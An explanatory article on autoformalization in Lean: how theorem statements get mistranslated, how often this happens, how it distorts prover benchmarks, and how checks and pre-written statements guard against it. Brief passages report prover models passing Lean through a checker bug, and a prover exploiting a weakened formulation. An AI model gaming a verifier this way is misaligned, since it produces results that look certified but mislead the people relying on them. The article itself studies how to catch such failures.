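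AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of all the geometry problems from those years, compared with 54% for the original. The 44 problems make up 88% of the total, so there were 50 in all, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them. Gemini translated only 33, so a person must have translated or corrected the statements of at least nine of the solved problems.

Even these provers use some facts from a figure, such as whether two points are distinct or whether two triangles have the same orientation (clockwise or counterclockwise). AlphaGeometry 2 lists these checks in its proofs. It runs them on a figure it drew from the formal statement, so it has exact coordinates and does not need to interpret an image. It is mainly exposed to error when the problem is translated from words into that statement, because a mistake there can produce a valid proof of a different theorem.

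## Theorem provers that prove a misread statement

The translation problem that AlphaGeometry 2 has with Olympiad questions comes up wherever people use formal provers. Mathematicians write theorems in ordinary language, and somebody has to restate each one in a formal language such as Lean before software can check its proof. Researchers call this autoformalization when a program, usually a language model, does the restating. Like the camera and network in a taxiing airplane, autoformalization produces the symbols that every later step relies on.

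### What Lean's checker certifies

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. Users can also ask Lean to list every axiom the proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, and if the list contains no others, the proof has no unfinished steps. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can run the proof through an independently written checker.

This certainty covers only proofs that reach the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let a search command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had accepted. At least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, depended on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but a model rewarded in training whenever the checker accepts its output will tend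 to find any remaining loophole.

Developers cannot fix the gap between a statement and its intended meaning in the same way. Lean can compare two formal statements, but the original theorem is in a human language and relies on conventions its author never wrote down.

### How a statement goes wrong

According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) In Lean, the hypotheses come first, in parentheses, and the conclusion follows the last colon:

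```
theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line reads "there is a point x in K such that, for every point y in K, f(y) is at most f(x)." If the translator leaves out `K.Nonempty`, the theorem becomes false, because the empty set is compact but has no points. This is an easy mistake because authors often omit "nonempty" when no reader would think of the empty set.

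A translator who keeps every hypothesis but swaps the two quantifiers gets a different conclusion:

```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

This reads "for every point y in K, there is a point x in K where f is at least as high." It is true of every function, continuous or not, because x can be y itself. Lean accepts a one-line proof:

```
fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl _⟩
```

The error shows in the false version because no prover can finish the proof, much as a geometry engine returns nothing when it misses the right-angle mark. Lean accepts the trivial version, so the user sees a theorem with the right name and a valid proof, and no sign of the error.

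Lean's arithmetic can also change the meaning of a formula that looks correct. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library's authors had to choose values where ordinary mathematics has none. For natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean, subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. This can make a true statement false or a false one true:

```
theorem smaller (n : ℕ) : n - 1 < n
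theorem nonneg (n : ℕ) : n - 5 ≥ 0
```

`smaller` is true for every n in ordinary arithmetic, but it fails in Lean at n = 0, because Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0, which is not less than 0. The second statement is trivially true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic, where 3 − 5 is −2. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives an example with division. Unless the author specifies another type of number, Lean treats 3/2 as a division of natural numbers, rounds it down, and will prove that 3/2 = 1.

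A theorem can also be empty, because nothing satisfies its hypotheses:

```
theorem empty (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 2) (h₂ : x < 1) : x = 7 := by
  exfalso; linarith
```

No number is both above 2 and below 1, so Lean accepts this proof and would accept a proof of any other conclusion from the same assumptions. Contradictory facts from a diagram let a geometry engine prove any answer in the same way. Real cases are harder to notice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem needed N to be the smallest period of a sequence, and the Lean version required that no smaller natural number be a period. But 0 is a natural number, and shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period. No positive N can meet the condition, so there are no cases to which the theorem applies.

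Sometimes the source is wrong before anyone translates it. A problem in ProverBench, another benchmark, gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. With n = 1, the printed formula gives x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40.

### How often it happens

The most detailed record of such mistakes comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. Google DeepMind runs the project with outside contributors. They have corrected 291 misformalizations and sorted them by cause:

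| Cause | What went wrong | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Wrong quantifier or connective, or a missing hypothesis | 140 | 48% |
| Semantic | The author overlooked how Lean handles a type or operation | 103 | 35% |
| Implicit convention | The source left out a condition that experts take for granted | 23 | 8% |
| Reporting | The source misquoted an earlier text | 15 | 5% |
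| Syntactic | Lean grouped the symbols differently, often because of a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Mathematical | The source contained a mathematical mistake | 1 | 0.3% |

The swapped quantifiers above would count as misrepresentation and the subtraction errors as semantic. Misrepresentation, semantic and syntactic errors make up 87% of the total, and in all of them the source was accurate and explicit. In the other 39 cases, the source was incomplete or wrong. In such cases, formalization can improve the original. For example, the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 978 asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values with no factor of a certain kind. Attempts to write it in Lean showed that the question needed several more conditions, and the revised wording includes them.

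An audit of 100 statements gives a better idea of the error rate than the 291 corrections do, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain uncorrected. The project's researchers drew the statements at random from those not marked as open. The audit found 14 that did not match their sources, a figure the researchers treat as a minimum. In seven of these, the meaning had shifted slightly without making the problem easier. Four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Human reviewers check every contribution to the collection, so they had missed these mistakes. The rate is probably higher for research-level statements, because a third of the sample was simple tests of definitions, which are less likely to be wrong.

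Error rates for machine translation vary with the model. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) allowed two specialized translators up to 128 attempts per problem. Human judges accepted about 66% of the translations from Herald and 89% from Kimina's autoformalizer. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) examined 400 outputs of a recent translator and found that four kinds of error, including dropped hypotheses and quantifier mistakes, accounted for 94% of the wrong ones.

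### How one mistake spreads

A wrong statement in a library can affect everything that builds on it, but the damage depends on the kind of statement. Suppose a library contains the trivial version of the extreme value theorem, with its one-line proof. The theorem is useless but true, so anything Lean derives from it is also true. If a later theorem is stated correctly, Lean's certificate for it is still valid.

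A false lemma can make later proofs unsound only if Lean accepts it without proof. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that later proofs can then use the statement as if it were an axiom. This is often legitimate. While the Riemann hypothesis was still open, mathematicians could assume it in this way and formalize results that depend on it, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains. But if someone leaves a `sorry` under the extreme value theorem without `K.Nonempty`, applying the theorem to the empty set produces a point in the empty set. From this contradiction, Lean will accept a proof that 1 = 0. Anyone who checked the proof's list of axioms would see the `sorry`.

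A wrong definition is harder to notice, because it has no proof for Lean to check, and it affects every statement that uses it. An early definition in the *Formal Conjectures* collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. Every polynomial has zero coefficients above its highest power, and zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem that began "if f has odd coefficients" was therefore vacuously true, and any conjecture that such a polynomial exists was false.

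Another definition in the collection concerned groups of polynomial growth. Roughly, these are groups in which the number of elements within n steps of the starting point is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The Lean version also applied the bound at n = 0, where the count is already 1. If d is positive, the bound at 0 is zero, so it fails. If d is 0, the bound is C for every n, which only a finite group can satisfy. If the growth function counts elements in this standard way, the Lean definition therefore covered only finite groups. The corrected version starts from n = 1.

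Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that finds the definitions that determine a given theorem's meaning. That meaning depends on the definitions in the theorem's statement and on every further definition they use, so the tool follows those links. It ignores links from proofs because the kernel has checked them, and a person doesn't need to read the lemmas used in a proof to know what the theorem means.

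For a theorem on the convergence of Fourier series, this cut the number of items to review from 1,963 to 5. In a project about Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, the list for the main theorem fell from 227 items to 14. The reduction averaged only 27% in a cryptography project, because its statements depend on long chains of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai prove that if a person finds every remaining item correct, the theorem means what it should, provided that the definitions in Lean's standard library and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, are also right.

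### Benchmarks with faulty statements

Misformalizations also distort measurements of how well AI systems prove theorems. miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, has 488 competition problems, each stated in both English and Lean. Ospanov and colleagues compared the two versions of every problem and found mismatches in more than half. Sixteen problems could not be proved as written. Many others were much easier in Lean than in the competition, for instance because the formal statement already contained the answer that contestants had to find.

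The team corrected more than 300 Lean statements and then ran a pipeline in which one model translated each problem from English into Lean and another proved it. With the strongest pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems in the original test set. The figure fell to 49.2% when the researchers gave no credit for theorems much simpler than the competition problem. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so most of the original gap came from the benchmark rather than the models.

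Faulty problem statements can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems that the researchers could prove were faulty, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Because a benchmark can contain both impossible and trivial problems, their effects on the overall score may partly cancel.

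The same team wrote programs that search Lean statements for common hazards, such as a division whose divisor might be zero. They ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the programs could prove that something was wrong. About half of those cases seem to come from the use of axioms in ProverBench's files, and the 13 versions include copies of the same problems, so the counts are not error rates.

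Some mismatches are harmless. In one of the audit's examples, the Lean version of a linear algebra theorem omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the condition essential, but the theorem holds for every vector space, so the Lean version is true and more general.

### Automatic checks on a translation

One way to test a formal statement is to try to refute it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that Google DeepMind's prover, AlphaProof, regularly attempts to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, and that people who inspect its successes mostly find misformalizations. A quick solution to a famous open problem therefore usually means that the problem was formalized incorrectly.

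This test catches only false statements, and only if the prover is strong enough to refute them. Four of the 100 audited statements had no proof as written, but AlphaProof's runs on the same 100 produced no disproofs. A suspiciously easy proof may expose a statement that is too weak, and the audit found three of these. Neither a disproof nor an easy proof would reveal the seven statements whose meaning had only shifted.

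In a vacuity test, a prover tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If it succeeds, the theorem is vacuously true. This test would catch the CombiBench problem, but it cannot detect hypotheses that are wrong yet consistent.

Test lemmas check definitions the way programmers test code. For polynomials with odd coefficients, a test might be to prove that 1 + x qualifies, which is impossible under the faulty definition. The *Formal Conjectures* collection has 2,144 such tests, about 98% of them with proofs, and 608 general facts about new definitions. Together these make up more than a third of its statements. This method catches an error only if somebody thinks of a test that exposes it.

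Back-translation converts the Lean statement back into English so that a model can compare the result with the original. Herald's developers used an automated judge of this kind, which accepted about 97% of the translations, while people accepted 66% of the same translations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FormalRx* that translating back into English can hide the error. For example, `n - 1 < n` naturally translates to "for every natural number n, n − 1 is less than n," which matches the original sentence word for word, although the Lean version is false.

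Models can also compare the English and Lean versions directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 both versions of 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people would have to check about three false alarms for each real error. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model for the task, mostly on statements in which another model had inserted errors on request. Its F1 score was 0.88, and it identified the faulty part of a statement 75% of the time, but inserted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

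Equivalence proofs use Lean, rather than a judge's opinion, to check whether two formal statements imply each other. But someone must supply a trusted version to compare against, as in the solver test that Singh and colleagues use. Mohammad and Sheikh's method avoids the need for a trusted version by generating small test statements from the English text, some of which should follow from the theorem and some of which should not. It translates them into Lean and checks which ones follow from the candidate statement.

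On 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements with known errors, the method caught 89.6% of the wrong formalizations and flagged 3.0% of the correct ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the wrong ones, and checking only that Lean accepts the statement as well formed caught 41.2%. If one in five formalizations were wrong, about 2.6% of those that passed the new method would be wrong.

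Two problems limit what this check can guarantee. First, the test statements also go through machine translation, so the check has perception errors too. Second, any two provable statements imply each other, because a true conclusion follows from any premise. The extreme value theorem and its trivial version are both provable, so they are equivalent under the paper's definition of faithfulness. The method can tell them apart only by treating a failure to find a proof within 30 seconds as a sign that one statement doesn't follow from the other. This difficulty is smaller for open problems, since nobody has a proof of either version.

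### Translating an argument

People also use Lean to find mistakes in proofs written in ordinary language by a person or a language model, which works only if the translation into Lean keeps the mistakes. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed single numbers, symbols or steps in correct proofs and had seven models translate the results. In one example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 and then x = 7, and the edit changes 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16, and Lean would reject the step. All seven models often restored the original content instead, so Lean can accept the proof even though the text contains an error.

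In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid proving misread statements by breaking a proof into small steps and scoring how well each Lean translation preserves the step's premises and conclusion. A result from Lean counts as strong evidence only if the score is high enough. On 350 Olympiad-style problems, the system found the first wrong step, or correctly found none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when the same language model judged the text directly. The faithfulness scores also come from a language model, so mistranslated steps can still pass.

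The author of a proof can better judge its translation, because the author knows what the proof was supposed to mean. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets students upload photographs of handwritten proofs, so each proof passes through text recognition before translation. The system then shows students in ordinary language how it interpreted every step, so they can check the interpretation before they trust the feedback.

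Formalizing an argument faithfully can expose a gap that the author missed. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes a failed attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine distinct squares. Fukui, a psychiatrist with no training in Lean, used AI agents to write the formal version. Lean accepted many parts of the argument, but the last step depended on a claim that the 60-page manuscript did not prove. After Fukui added it as an explicit hypothesis, Lean verified that the theorem follows from it.

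### Statements that people fix in advance

The strongest protection against a misread statement is to have people write and check it before anyone has a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time when a smooth force acts on it. A system of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17.

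The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle it. A and B assert that the motion stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. C and D assert that it can break down when a smooth force is allowed, and OpenAI's system proved both. Someone told only that "Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up" might think the theorem covers fluids with no outside force, which it does not. Reading the formal statement removes that ambiguity.

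OpenAI's system did not write that formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean proof uses the version already in its collection, with changes only to details such as imports and notation. Mathematicians also used statements from the collection to confirm two other 2026 results on long-standing questions, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem. A statement written in advance can't have been shaped to fit the proof, and other people have had time to find mistakes in it, though the collection's audit shows that such statements can still be wrong.

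Erdős problem 124 in the collection shows why the direction of a mistake matters. Its Lean version initially had an unintended hypothesis. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, the AI system that proved it, Aristotle, never used the hypothesis, so its proof also works without it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended. Both accounts can be right if the question itself, and not only its Lean version, was easier than the one Erdős had in mind.

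The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, is a stricter test of this approach, because at first there was no proof for people to read. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had written with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Fukui, it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Confidence in the result therefore rested on the checkers and on the statement, which was already in Mathlib:

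```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

Under the Riemann hypothesis, every point s where the Riemann zeta function equals zero has a real part of one half, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Because `s.re`, the real part of s, is a real number, Lean reads 1/2 as one half and doesn't round it down to 0.

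The statement includes the condition `s ≠ 1` because the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed a flaw in an earlier wording. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to return one, and nobody had chosen it deliberately. If that value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, making the formal hypothesis false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, so the earlier wording was safe, but the current one excludes the point anyway. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the formal statement and was published the year before the proof appeared.

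The day after the release, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also tested whether Mathlib's statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. He combined the theorem with separate formal proofs that the hypothesis is equivalent to certain arithmetic inequalities that don't mention the zeta function's zeros. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function had been wrong, the equivalence proofs would almost certainly have failed.

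Most theorems have no formal statement written in advance, so people have to audit the statement afterward. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how language models wrote a complete Lean proof of a theorem behind a major result in quantum complexity theory. A tool confirmed that the theorem matched a separate target statement. The project's team and an author of the original paper then read the target and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic building blocks, looking for weakened conclusions and hidden hypotheses.

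Some fields lack even the formal definitions needed to state their theorems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Lean still had no definition of a quantum field theory in September 2026. Anyone who formalizes a theorem in such a field has to write the missing definitions along with the statement, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.
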